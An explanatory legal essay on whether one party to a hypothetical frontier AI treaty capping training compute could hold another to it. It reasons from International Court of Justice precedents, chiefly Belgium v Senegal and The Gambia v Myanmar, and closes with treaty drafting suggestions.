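# Whether any party to a frontier AI treaty could demand another's compliance: the precedent of Belgium v Senegal

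## How one state can hold another to a treaty

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. No public prosecutor enforces it. If one party breaks it, the others can protest, demand that the breach stop or, if the states concerned have consented to a court's jurisdiction, sue. The main court for such suits is the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague. Most states that sue there claim harm to themselves or their citizens. In 2012, in *Belgium v Senegal*, the Court held that any party to the Convention against Torture may hold another party responsible for a breach, even if the breach did not harm the party making the claim. Whether a treaty on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) could work the same way depends on its wording and on what the parties can find out about one another.

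Suppose a frontier AI treaty forbids training models above a certain size, and State A suspects State B of training one in a data centre on B's own territory. A has not yet suffered any loss, such as harm to its citizens or an attack on its networks. May A demand that B stop, and if B refuses, to whom can A take the demand?

A frontier AI treaty would probably regulate a few things that outsiders might be able to measure. The most obvious is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. The treaty could cap it or require a licence above a threshold. It could also oblige the parties to test models before release, protect the files that hold a trained model against theft, and keep a register of large data centres. Each party would have two reasons to care whether the others comply. First, a dangerous model can do harm far from where it was trained,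 because thieves can copy it and its users can run it against targets anywhere. Second, if state A holds back while state B trains, A loses commercial and military ground, so A will keep its promise only as long as it believes B is keeping the same one.

### Four questions in one complaint

A's complaint can fail at four different points, which people often run together.

One requirement is legal interest, which means that state B must owe the duty to state A. Whether it does depends on the terms of the treaty. If B made its promise only to an international AI agency, A may have no right of its own to demand compliance.

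Standing is A's entitlement to bring a particular claim. It usually follows from a legal interest, and judges often treat the two together, but a state can have standing to seek only part of what it wants. A might be entitled to demand that B stop training but not to claim money for itself. A might also have waived its claim.

Jurisdiction is a court's power to decide a dispute, and between states it depends on their consent. States often give that consent in a compromissory clause, a treaty article that sends disputes about the treaty to a court or to arbitration. B may have excluded this clause through a reservation, a statement made on joining a treaty that excludes one of its provisions. A then keeps its right and can still raise the matter with B, but no court will hear the case.

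State A still has to prove that the training run took place and exceeded the limit, and nearly all the evidence is inside State B's data centre. A's legal interest in B's compliance does not entitle A's experts to inspect the data centre.

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. In both of the lawsuits described below, the court had jurisdiction, but the claims failed because the claimants had no legal interest.

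### Duties exchanged in pairs and duties owed to everyone

Whether A has a legal interest depends on the kind of duty B has broken. Longobardo (2021) explains in *The Standing of Indirectly Injured States in the Litigation of Community Interests* that older international law worked almost entirely through exchanges between two states. Fields such as diplomatic relations still largely do. A and B, for example, protect each other's embassies. If B lets a mob into A's embassy, A has a complaint, but a third state whose own embassy is safe ordinarily has none.

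This holds however many states sign the treaty. A treaty with a hundred parties can be a set of two-sided bargains in one text, so that each breach affects only one other party. An AI treaty could easily contain some duties of this sort. If B promises to supply A with chips for civilian use and the chips never arrive, the dispute is between A and B.

A cap on training cannot be split into separate duties between pairs of states. B cannot respect the cap towards A while breaking it towards State C, because the same training run either exceeds the limit or does not. Obligations *erga omnes partes*, Latin for "towards all the parties", are duties that each party to a treaty owes to all the others, so that each has a legal interest in their performance. Obligations *erga omnes*, "towards all", are wider because a state owes them to the international community as a whole. They usually come from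 custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. Longobardo distinguishes the two by whether all states hold the legal interest or only the members of a treaty.

Only the narrower category matters for AI, because no customary rule forbids a state to train a large model. The duty would come only from a treaty, so a state that did not join would not owe it and would have no right, as a party, to demand that others comply.

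### The Court and the common interest, 1951 to 1970

The International Court of Justice first described this kind of shared interest in *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), an advisory opinion on a different question. In November 1950 the UN General Assembly had asked the court whether a state could join the Genocide Convention with a reservation that some existing parties objected to. By seven votes to five, the judges held that it could if the reservation was compatible with the Convention's object and purpose.

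To reach that answer, the majority had to decide what sort of treaty it was. On the traditional view, a treaty is like a contract, and no party may alter the terms for itself without the consent of all the others. The majority thought this view was a poor fit for a convention with a purely humanitarian purpose. Its parties, they wrote, "do not have any interests of their own" and share only a common interest in achieving its aims, so it made no sense to look for "a perfect contractual balance between rights and duties".

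The majority used the common interest to make joining the Convention easier, and did not discuss whether an unharmed party could sue over a breach. Later judges concluded that it could. The passage also suits an AI treaty less well than it suits the Genocide Convention. A state gives up no legitimate advantage by promising not to commit genocide, but a state that caps its own training runs gives up something it wants, and it will closely compare its sacrifice with its rivals'. The case for a common interest in an AI treaty would have to rest on the shared danger, and drafters who want every party to be able to complain would do well to name that danger in the preamble as the reason for the treaty. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court returned to the question of which treaties give every party a claim.

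Fifteen years after the genocide opinion, the Court rejected claims by two states that had sued to defend an interest of this kind. South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a mandate from the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. The mandate obliged it to promote the well-being of the inhabitants. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued in November 1960, alleging, among other things, that South Africa was failing in that duty and had broken a ban on military bases in the territory. South Africa objected that the case affected no material interest of either state or its nationals.

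In 1962 the Court rejected that objection and three others, and the case went forward. A judge of the International Court of Justice (1966), writing separately at the end of the case, quoted the key finding that the League's members "were understood to have a legal right or interest" in South Africa's observance of its obligations, including those towards the inhabitants. But in 1966 the Court rejected the claims because Ethiopia and Liberia had not established a legal right or interest in their subject matter. The judges split seven to seven, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966* (1966), and the President, Sir Percy Spender, broke the tie with his casting vote. The Court did not rule on how South Africa had treated the inhabitants or on whether the mandate was still in force.

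The prevailing judges divided the mandate's provisions into two kinds. Some gave individual League members rights for themselves or their nationals, and a member could sue over those. Others governed the conduct of the mandate. South Africa owed these duties to the League, which supervised them through its Council, and a single member had a say only by taking part in the League's organs. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a government holding a mandate would have been caught between the differing views of some fifty states.

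Ethiopia and Liberia relied on the mandate's compromissory clause, which covered any dispute whatever between South Africa and another League member about the mandate's provisions. The International Court of Justice held that such a clause is procedural, meaning that it gives access to a court to states that already have rights under the treaty but does not create those rights. The Court decided the case on this distinction between jurisdiction and legal interest.

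The applicants also argued that individual members of the League had to be able to sue. They said the League no longer existed and its Council had never been able to impose its views on a government holding a mandate, so without such suits South Africa could ignore its duties at will. The judges accepted that this might be the consequence, but replied that international obligations had always, as a rule, been unenforceable by any legal process. They added that international law did not then recognise an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest.

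The judgment's weight is open to question because it rested on a casting vote, with half of the bench against it. *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Louis Mbanefo* treats a general interest in the proper performance of a multilateral treaty as a sufficient basis for a claim. Spender himself, with his colleague Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, had earlier accepted that parties to a treaty may have a legal interest in its observance even when a breach has not affected them directly. The judges disagreed about whether the mandate conferred such an interest, and the prevailing judges wanted to see it in the text. They contrasted the mandate with the treaties that protected minorities in Europe after the First World War, which gave members of the League Council a right of action on behalf of the minorities and specified in advance that a difference of opinion would count as an international dispute.

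Drafters of an AI treaty will probably want an agency or council to supervise the parties. B's lawyers could then argue, as South Africa's did, that B answers only to that body. The drafters could rule out this argument with one sentence stating that each party owes these duties to every other party and may invoke another's breach on its own, whatever the agency does. A broad compromissory clause would not rule it out.

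The Court itself changed its position four years later, in a case about an electricity company. Barcelona Traction operated in Spain but was incorporated in Canada, and a Spanish court had declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who by its account held 88 per cent of the shares in a company worth about 88.6 million US dollars net. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). It held that Spain's measures had been directed at the company, so any right to complain on the company's behalf did not belong to the shareholders' state. The shareholders' loss made no difference because, in the Court's words, "not a mere interest affected, but solely a right infringed involves responsibility".

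In reaching that result, the judges distinguished the case from those involving obligations a state owes to the international community as a whole. They said these obligations are "the concern of all States", and that the rights involved are so important that every state has a legal interest in protecting them. Their examples were the bans on aggression and genocide, and basic human rights such as protection from slavery and racial discrimination. This passage brought the term *erga omnes* into general use, although Belgium's claim did not depend on it. The judges did not explain how a state might go to court over such an obligation, and none of their examples resembles a limit on training compute.

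Both parts of the Barcelona Traction judgment bear on State A. Together, they mean a claimant must show that the respondent owed it the duty. Damage is not enough, and it is not always required. Belgium could point to large losses but had no right to claim for them, while a state that complains of genocide on the other side of the world may have a right to claim without having lost anything.

### What an injured and a non-injured state may claim

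The Articles on State Responsibility contain the fullest statement of who may complain about a breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed them in 2001 and published them with a commentary in its yearbook for that year (International Law Commission, 2007). The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly annexed them to a resolution, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2002), which "takes note" of them and leaves their future adoption open. Courts and governments still rely on them widely as evidence of the general law.

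Under Article 42, a state is injured if the other state owed the duty to it individually, as with the embassy. If the duty was owed to a group of states, a member is injured if the breach "specially affects" it, or if the breach radically changes the position of all the other members with respect to their own further performance of the duty. One party's secret training run could therefore injure every other party to an AI treaty, if it destroys their reason to hold back. An injured state may demand that the wrongdoer stop the breach and make full reparation by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology.

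Under Article 48, a non-injured state may invoke a breach if the duty protects a collective interest of a group to which that state belongs, or if the wrongdoer owed the duty to the international community as a whole. Longobardo prefers to call such states "indirectly injured", arguing that a breach of a shared duty injures every state to which the wrongdoer owed it. They can claim less than a directly injured state. They may demand that the wrongdoer stop the breach and give assurances and guarantees that it will not happen again. They may also demand reparation, but only in the interest of the injured state or of those whom the duty was meant to benefit, not for themselves.

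Cessation is the most valuable of these remedies for the suspected training run, but the duty to stop applies only while the wrongful act continues. A training run may end within months, and B could then reply that there is nothing left to stop. A could ask for restoration of the earlier situation, which might mean deleting the model, but it would have to argue that this served the beneficiaries of the treaty. The treaty's drafters can avoid this problem by forbidding parties to keep or use such a model as well as to train it, so that the breach continues for as long as a party keeps the model.

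Most frontier developers are companies, which creates another problem for the treaty's wording. Under the UN General Assembly's text, a private group's conduct counts as the state's own if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and in a few other situations. If the treaty said only that no party shall train such a model, B could answer that a private firm trained it. A duty to prevent anyone on B's territory from training one would close that gap.

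A must first give B notice of its claim. If B ignores the notice, the Articles allow an injured state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make B comply, such as withholding something it owes B under another treaty. Article 54 leaves open whether a non-injured state such as A may do the same. The Articles also give no court jurisdiction over the dispute, so A could take B to court only if B had consented, in the AI treaty or elsewhere.

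Article 48 was also bold for its time. James Crawford, who completed the Articles as the Commission's special rapporteur, conceded that it rested more on principle than on established practice. In 2001, the Court's best-known ruling on a state that sued without an injury of its own was still its refusal in 1966.

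## Belgium v Senegal: the 2012 judgment on the Convention against Torture

In 2012, forty-six years after rejecting the claims of Ethiopia and Liberia, the Court ruled in favour of Belgium, which was in a similar position. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute a former president of Chad for torture or extradite him. None of his alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the alleged torture.

### A former president in Dakar

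Hissène Habré seized power in Chad in June 1982 and ruled for eight years, during which his government allegedly tortured and killed political opponents and made others disappear. Idriss Déby overthrew him in December 1990. Senegal gave Habré asylum, and he was still living in Dakar when the International Court of Justice ruled in *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)* (2012).

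In January 2000, seven Chadians and an association of victims filed a criminal complaint in Dakar against Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. An investigating judge indicted him and placed him under house arrest. In July, the Dakar Court of Appeal annulled the proceedings because Senegalese law at the time gave the courts no power over crimes allegedly committed abroad by a foreigner against foreigners. Senegal's Court of Cassation upheld that decision in March 2001.

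Other complainants turned to Belgium, whose law then allowed its courts to hear cases about grave crimes committed anywhere. Between November 2000 and December 2001, 21 people complained to a Belgian investigating judge. Three of them were Belgian, but had acquired that nationality after the events. In September 2005 the judge issued an arrest warrant for Habré, and Belgium asked Senegal to extradite him. On 25 November the Dakar Court of Appeal held that an ordinary court could not deal with a former head of state's official acts, although Chad had told the Belgian judge three years earlier that it had lifted Habré's immunity.

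The next day Senegal referred the matter to the African Union, which in July 2006 told Senegal to try him "on behalf of Africa". Senegal amended its criminal law in 2007 and its constitution in 2008 to make a trial possible, but said it could not pay for one alone. Belgium sued on 19 February 2009.

Belgium's case rested on linked duties in the Convention that aim to deny torturers a refuge. Article 5 requires each party to give its courts jurisdiction over torture committed on its territory or by its nationals, and allows it to add cases in which the victim is its national. Under Article 5(2), its courts must also be able to try any suspect present in its territory, wherever the torture took place, unless it extradites him. Article 6(2) requires a state where a suspect is present to make a preliminary inquiry immediately. If that state does not extradite him, Article 7(1) requires it to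 submit the case to its prosecuting authorities, who may still decide that the evidence does not justify a trial.

### The route through Article 30

Both states had joined the Convention without reservations, so Article 30, its compromissory clause, applied to them in full. A party can use that clause only if negotiation cannot settle the dispute, the party has asked for arbitration, and six months have passed since the request without agreement on how to organise the arbitration.

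Senegal denied that there was a dispute, since it accepted that it had to prosecute or extradite Habré. The Court considers that a dispute exists when one side makes a claim and the other positively opposes it. Belgium had complained several times that Senegal was doing neither, and Senegal had replied that it was complying by taking the case to the African Union. The judges unanimously found that this was a dispute about Articles 6(2) and 7(1).

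The Court asked whether there had been a genuine attempt to negotiate, and whether it had failed or reached deadlock. Belgium had sent four diplomatic notes between January and June 2006 that expressly referred to the procedure in Article 30, and neither government had changed its position. In the last note, dated 20 June, Belgium asked for arbitration. Senegal maintained that this note never arrived, but it also failed to answer a reminder in May 2007. The Court treated the silence as an inability to agree and did not require Belgium to have proposed details such as who would sit on the tribunal. Belgium sued more than two years after requesting arbitration.

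Serge Sur, the judge ad hoc Senegal had appointed for this case, accepted that result with some reluctance. In his *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Sur* (2012), he complained that Belgium had mixed its request with offers of further talks and judicial cooperation, so Senegal could fairly wonder whether the request still stood. He would have required a separate document setting out the dispute and the proposed arrangements. A state complaining under an AI treaty would be wise to send one anyway.

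Belgium filed its application three years after its first note under Article 30. It could wait that long because Habré was staying in Senegal. State B, however, could finish a training run before even the six-month period expired. An AI treaty that copied Article 30 would need a much shorter period, or a right to seek provisional measures while the parties were still negotiating. Belgium could not ask for such measures until it filed its case, and the Court declined to order any after Senegal promised at the hearing not to let Habré leave the country.

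The Court declined to hear two of Belgium's claims because the two states had no live dispute over them when Belgium sued. The first was that Senegal had taken too long to give its courts the jurisdiction required by Article 5(2). Senegal had changed its law in 2007, as Belgium acknowledged, though the Court could still consider how the delay had affected Senegal's other duties. The second was that customary law obliged Senegal to prosecute Habré for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In its letters before the lawsuit, Belgium had accused Senegal of breaching only the Convention, so the Court found no earlier dispute about customary law. Judge Ronny Abraham would have heard this claim because the disagreement had become plain in court, but he would have rejected it because he found no such customary rule.

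State A's first letter of complaint should therefore list every provision that A thinks B has broken. If B fixes a breach before A sues, A may lose that part of its case.

### Why Belgium could sue

Senegal objected that Belgium had no standing because none of the victims had been Belgian when the alleged crimes took place. Belgium replied that its own criminal investigation and extradition request put it in a special position. It also argued that any party could demand performance, whatever the victims' nationality. The Court considered this broader argument first and went no further. Its reasoning takes up only a few paragraphs and runs as follows:

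1. According to its preamble, the Convention's object and purpose is to make the struggle against torture more effective throughout the world.
2. The parties therefore have a common interest, "in view of their shared values", in preventing torture and in denying torturers impunity.
3. The duties to inquire and to prosecute arise because a suspect is present in a party's territory, regardless of anyone's nationality or of where the torture took place. All the other parties therefore have a common interest in that state's compliance.
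4. It follows that the state owes these duties to all the other parties, which makes them obligations *erga omnes partes*.
5. Any party may therefore claim that another has breached such a duty and seek an end to the breach.
6. Belgium is a party, so it has standing.

For the fourth step, the judges relied on the Court's earlier statements about common and legal interests in the 1951 genocide opinion and *Barcelona Traction*. For the fifth, they argued that if a claimant needed a special interest, "in many cases no State would be in the position" to make a claim.

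Much of this would apply to a training cap. Just as Senegal's duties arose from Habré's presence on its territory, the cap would bind B because the data centre is on B's territory, regardless of who might later suffer from the model. The appeal to "shared values", like the 1951 passage on genocide, would apply less easily because the parties to an AI treaty would also be rivals.

This kind of standing is limited. It allowed Belgium to have the breach established and ended, but the Court did not say that Belgium could claim anything for itself. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012), Judge Hisashi Owada argued that Belgium, simply as a party to the Convention, could insist that Senegal comply but could not claim Habré's extradition. Nor could it demand the immediate notification due under Article 6(4) to states with their own basis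 for prosecuting a suspect. An AI treaty built the same way might let A insist that B obey the cap but give A no right to information about B's training runs.

The Court expressly left open whether Belgium also had a special interest. Judge Leonid Skotnikov, in *Separate opinion of Judge Skotnikov* (2012), found this surprising. He wrote that Belgium had sued as an injured state and had claimed standing simply as a party only in the alternative, when a judge asked about it. By relying on the alternative ground, his colleagues avoided the awkward question of whether Belgium could prosecute crimes against people who became Belgian only later.

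The judgment also limited Senegal's duty to prosecute to torture allegedly committed after 26 June 1987, when the Convention began to bind Senegal, because treaties do not normally apply retroactively. Belgium could ask for a ruling on Senegal's compliance from 25 July 1999, when it too became bound. Under the same rule on retroactivity, a ban on training certain models would not cover those that a state had trained before joining, unless the text said so.

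### The case against the Court's reading

Skotnikov, Sur and Judge Xue Hanqin (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Xue*, 2012) all accepted that parties can share an interest in compliance, but denied that this interest alone entitles each of them to sue. Skotnikov still voted to admit Belgium's claims because he thought its criminal proceedings and extradition request were reason enough.

Their main argument came from the Convention's text. Article 21 lets one party complain about another to the Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the Convention, but only if both have accepted the procedure. Sur pointed out that either party can withdraw its acceptance at any time. Article 30(2) allows a state to exclude the Court's jurisdiction when it joins, as the United States and China have done. Xue reasoned that if the drafters had wanted each party to owe these duties to all the others,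 they would have made both procedures compulsory. Sur argued that the optional complaints procedure existed to make up for the lack of a general right to complain.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because Articles 21 and 30 determine who may hear a complaint, and a state can owe a duty to every other party while refusing to let a court or committee judge its performance. The Court itself treated jurisdiction and legal interest as separate questions in 1966, and Ethiopia and Liberia lost their case as a result. The optional clauses show that governments wanted control over who would judge them, but they are weaker evidence of which states each government owed its duties to.

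Skotnikov's comparison with the European Convention on Human Rights is harder to answer. Article 33 of that treaty provides that any party "may refer to the Court any alleged breach" by another, and the treaty allows no reservations to the European Court's jurisdiction. He asked, in effect, why anyone would write such a right down if it could follow from a common interest alone. Part of the answer is that Article 33 also gives the European Court jurisdiction, which a common interest could not do. But the comparison does show that by 1984 drafters who wanted every party to be able to sue had a model to copy, and that the Convention against Torture does not follow it.

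The critics also found little support for the ruling in earlier practice. Xue listed five cases since *Barcelona Traction* in which the Court had mentioned obligations *erga omnes*. The Court had not held in any of them that a common interest alone entitled a state to sue. Sur wrote that the Court had produced the obligation "like a rabbit from a magician's hat". He found no evidence that, in the Convention's 25 years in force, parties had demanded prosecutions abroad simply because they were parties. Belgium had not asked Chad to prosecute anyone, though most of the perpetrators were still there. It had also demanded nothing of Senegal when it joined the Convention in 1999, although Habré was well known to be living there.

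Governments may leave a right unused because pressing it would lose them goodwill and gain them nothing, so the lack of practice does not settle whether the right existed. But it is a reason for caution about relying on such rights. States might use them more often under an AI treaty, since competitors would have a selfish reason to complain.

The judges also disagreed about the Articles on State Responsibility. Xue relied on the "specially affected" test in Article 42. The Court's conclusion closely matches Article 48, which does not require a state to be specially affected, though the judgment never cites that article. Sur objected that the International Law Commission had regarded the provisions on non-injured states as developing the law, not as established custom. Skotnikov read the Commission's commentary as saying that some treaties let any party invoke a breach, but not that treaties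 silent on the matter do so. They had a fair point about the law as it stood in 2012, but the Court has since repeated its reasoning in several cases, so the objection is less useful to a government that wants to resist a claim today.

The best argument for the Court's reading is that a narrower one could leave torturers with the safe havens the Convention was supposed to abolish. Sur would have given the right to demand a prosecution only to the states that Article 5(1) obliges to establish jurisdiction because the torture took place on their territory or the suspect is their national. In Habré's case, that meant Chad. *Declaration of Judge Donoghue* considers a torturer who abuses his fellow citizens at home and then flees abroad. On a narrow reading, his own state might be the only one entitled to complain, and its government might decide not to. Donoghue wrote that the host state's duties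 "could be entirely hollow" unless each party owed them to all the others. She added that this might not be true of the duties in every provision of the Convention.

Xue thought this worry unfounded because the Committee against Torture already protected the common interest, but Habré's case suggests otherwise. In May 2006 the Committee found that Senegal had violated Articles 5(2) and 7(1) and gave it 90 days to report what it had done in response, but six years later Senegal had still not put Habré on trial.

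Donoghue's problem is worse for a secret training run, which may harm nobody until someone uses the model. If only states with visible damage could complain, no party could enforce the treaty until it was too late to prevent the harm.

### The order and Habré's trial

After the Court admitted the claims, Senegal offered little in its defence. It produced no evidence that it had ever held a preliminary inquiry. When the investigating judge interviewed Habré in 2000, he only established Habré's identity and told him of the accusations. In 2010, Senegal told the court of the Economic Community of West African States that no proceedings against Habré were under way.

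The International Court of Justice also rejected Senegal's reasons for the delay, which included a lack of money, the referral to the African Union, and the West African court's 2010 ruling that only a special international tribunal could try Habré. Senegal could not rely on gaps in its own law either, because a state may not use domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. Under an AI treaty, B could expect the same answer if it passed the complaint to an international agency and waited, or argued that its laws gave it no power over a private laboratory.

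The sixteen judges voted as follows.

| Point decided | Vote | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The Court has jurisdiction over the claims under Articles 6(2) and 7(1) | Unanimous | None |
| It has no jurisdiction over the customary-law claims | 14 to 2 | Abraham, Sur |
| The claims under Articles 6(2) and 7(1) are admissible | 14 to 2 | Xue, Sur |
| Senegal breached Article 6(2) by failing to hold an immediate inquiry | 14 to 2 | Yusuf, Xue |
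| Senegal breached Article 7(1) by failing to submit the case for prosecution | 14 to 2 | Xue, Sur |
| Senegal must submit the case without further delay if it does not extradite Habré | Unanimous | None |

Skotnikov disagreed with the reasoning on standing, so at most thirteen judges supported it. Xue and Sur did not accept that Belgium was entitled to demand Senegal's compliance, but they agreed that Senegal had to act and voted for the final order.

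Belgium also had an advantage that State A would probably lack. The suspect's address was public, and Senegal's own statements showed that it had not opened a case, so the judges had to interpret the Convention and assess Senegal's excuses but not uncover hidden facts.

A month after the judgment, Senegal and the African Union agreed to create a special court in Dakar, the Extraordinary African Chambers. On 30 May 2016 it convicted Habré of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture and sentenced him to life in prison. An appeals chamber upheld the sentence in 2017, and he died in 2021 while serving it. The judgment probably hastened the trial, but it was not the only cause. Donors had agreed on a budget of 8.6 million euros in November 2010, the African Union had been pressing for a special tribunal since January 2011, and a new Senegalese president had taken office a few months before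 the ruling.

### Canada and the Netherlands v Syria

Canada and the Netherlands were the first states to use the 2012 reading against another government under the same Convention. The Netherlands announced in September 2020 that it would hold Syria responsible for torture, and Canada joined it in March 2021. They went through the steps in Article 30 and sued in June 2023, nearly three years after the Dutch announcement, which is about as long as Belgium had needed.

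They also asked for provisional measures, which the Court ordered on 16 November 2023, according to its docket for *Application of the Convention against Torture*. At that stage claimants need only show that they plausibly have the right to sue, and the judges accepted, on the reasoning of *Belgium v Senegal*, that being parties to the Convention was enough for now. The Court ordered Syria to preserve the evidence and to "take all measures within its power to prevent acts of torture", as quoted in the news report *Top UN court orders Syria to stop torture programme*. The order came five months after the application, which is fast for the Court but perhaps still too slow for a dispute over a training run.

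The Syria case also weakens Xue's argument that the Committee can protect the common interest. Article 20 of the Convention allows the Committee to investigate signs of systematic torture on its own initiative, but Syria had excluded that article by a reservation. Syria had not excluded Article 30, so other parties could still take it to court.

The Syrian government fell on 8 December 2024. According to Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada (2024), the claimants asked for more time to take account of new facts. The Court moved the deadline for their full written case from February to 3 June 2025, and they filed it that day. *Position Paper Issued by a Number of Syrian Civil Society Organizations* (2026), from Syrian civil society organisations and victims' associations, gives October 2026 as the deadline for Syria's reply. The organisations stress that the interim order still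 binds the new authorities, because the duty belongs to the Syrian state whoever governs it. The new government has welcomed the claimants' efforts and promised to end torture, but the organisations cite continuing reports of torture in detention centres and of lost or neglected evidence. The case was still at the written stage when they published the paper in June 2026, so the Court has yet to apply its 2012 reading of the Convention in a final judgment against Syria.

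### Writing the right into an AI treaty

The Court inferred Belgium's standing, and most objections to the judgment concern that inference. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the dispute by granting standing expressly. A clause might read: "Each Party owes the obligations in Articles 3 to 6 to every other Party. Any Party may invoke a breach of them and refer it to the Court, whether or not the breach has injured that Party." The first sentence would establish the legal interest that the judges had to derive from the torture convention's preamble. The second, like Article 33 of the European Convention, would provide the right to complain and a court to hear the complaint.

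The drafters should name the articles that any party can enforce, because Donoghue's caution about the Convention against Torture would also apply to an AI treaty. Limits on training, safety tests and the protection of model files are natural candidates, but a promise to supply one country with chips is not. If the treaty also created an optional complaints procedure before an AI agency, the drafters should state that it does not replace the right to sue. Otherwise B's lawyers could cite the procedure against that right, as Xue and Sur cited Article 21.

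An express right could make governments more reluctant to sign, because any rival in the treaty could take them to court. A state may demand permission to opt out. If negotiators have to concede that, they should let the state opt out only of the court's jurisdiction and keep the first sentence binding on everyone. The other parties could then still demand compliance through diplomacy or in the treaty's own meetings, and B could not object that they had no legal interest in its training runs.

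## The Gambia v Myanmar: a state without injury wins on the merits

Belgium had opened its own criminal investigation before it sued Senegal. The Gambia, a small West African country, had no such link to Myanmar when it sued in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. None of the victims were Gambian nationals, and The Gambia had suffered no loss. On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide and ordered it to compensate the Rohingya. This was the first such finding against a state in the Court's 80 years, according to AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026).

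### One letter and a month's wait

Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine in August 2017, after an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh that year, and the Court later accepted an estimate that the operations had killed at least 10,000 people. Those figures come from *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide that cites the judgment by paragraph. The Gambia took up the Rohingya's cause after its attorney-general visited a refugee camp in Bangladesh, according to The Statesman's *Accepting reality*, and the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC) backed it.

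The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note on 11 October 2019, asking it to comply with the Genocide Convention. Myanmar did not answer, and exactly a month later The Gambia filed its application. Belgium had needed three years to complete the preliminary steps in Article 30 of the Convention against Torture. Article IX of the Genocide Convention, the compromissory clause, has no such steps, so either side of a dispute can take it straight to the Court. Article IX is a much better model for a treaty about training runs that may last only a few months.

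The application included a request for provisional measures, which the Court granted unanimously 73 days later, on 23 January 2020, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). The Court ordered Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, and to ensure that its army and any armed groups under its influence committed none. Myanmar also had to preserve evidence and report to the Court after four months, then every six months until the case ended.

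The rest of the case went much more slowly.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 November 2019 | The Gambia applies to the Court and requests provisional measures |
| 23 January 2020 | The Court orders provisional measures |
| October 2020 | The Gambia files its full written case |
| 20 January 2021 | Myanmar raises preliminary objections, which suspend the proceedings on the merits |
| 22 July 2022 | The Court rejects the objections |
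| August 2023 | Myanmar files its written answer |
| December 2024 | Myanmar files its last written pleading |
| 12 to 29 January 2026 | The Court hears the merits |
| 19 November 2026 | The Court gives judgment |

The judgment came seven years after the application. Myanmar's objections took up eighteen months of that time, and the pandemic and several extensions account for part of the rest. A developer could train several generations of models in seven years, so under an AI treaty the interim order would probably matter more to State A than the final judgment.

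### Three objections that failed unanimously

The Court ruled on Myanmar's four preliminary objections in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022). The judges disagreed only on the objection about standing.

Myanmar argued that The Gambia was acting as a proxy for the real claimant, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which cannot sue because only states may appear before the Court. The judges replied that The Gambia had sued in its own name over its own rights under the Convention, and that an organisation's support did not change this. They found no evidence of an abuse of process. A small party to an AI treaty could therefore bring a case that many other governments want brought but do not want to bring themselves. This could be useful if the states best able to detect a breach also have the most trade to lose by suing.

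Myanmar also argued that no dispute existed because it had never expressly rejected specific claims by The Gambia. The judges answered that requiring an express rejection would let a government block any lawsuit by keeping quiet. They found evidence of a dispute in speeches at the UN General Assembly in 2018 and 2019. The Gambia's vice-president had announced that her government would lead efforts to bring the Rohingya issue to the Court, and a minister from Myanmar had dismissed the UN investigators' reports as "biased and flawed". The Gambia's speeches did not mention the Genocide Convention, but they referred clearly enough to its subject matter. Myanmar's failure to answer the October note confirmed the disagreement.

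The third of these objections rested on a reservation Myanmar made when it joined the Convention in 1956. It excluded Article VIII, under which any party may call on the "competent organs" of the UN to act against genocide. Myanmar argued that the Court was one of those organs, so the reservation barred uninjured states from suing. The judges held that Article VIII concerns political bodies, which act at their discretion, and that Article IX governs recourse to the Court. Myanmar had made no reservation to Article IX. An AI treaty would probably have a similar pair of articles, one on complaints to its agency and one on lawsuits. The drafters should add that a party that opts out of the complaints procedure can still be sued.

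### Standing without any link to the events

On standing, Myanmar's lawyers tried to confine *Belgium v Senegal* to its facts. They said Belgium had considered itself specially affected because of its own proceedings against Habré. They pointed out that the Convention against Torture provides for trials far from the scene of the crime, whereas the Genocide Convention obliges only the state where the genocide took place to hold them. Even if every party could hold Myanmar responsible in some general sense, they argued, only a specially affected state could sue.

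The judges disagreed by fifteen votes to one. As in 2012, they reasoned from the parties' common interest and required no special interest. Each party, "without distinction", may invoke another's responsibility for a breach, including by suing. The Court held that Myanmar's distinction between invoking responsibility and suing "has no basis in law". This helps State A because, once an AI treaty establishes a duty owed to all parties and B has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, B cannot concede that A has a legal interest and still deny it access to the Court.

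Myanmar made two arguments from the text of Article IX. The first was that the article refers to "disputes", not "any disputes". The second was that it lets "any of the parties to the dispute" go to the Court, whereas an alternative draft would have named any party to the Convention. The judges rejected both. They found that the word "disputes" was common in such clauses, and it had been in the UN Secretary-General's first draft without causing debate. They read the reference to parties to the dispute as meaning only that a state needs a dispute of its own before it can sue. Drafters can prevent both arguments by writing "any Party" and "any dispute".

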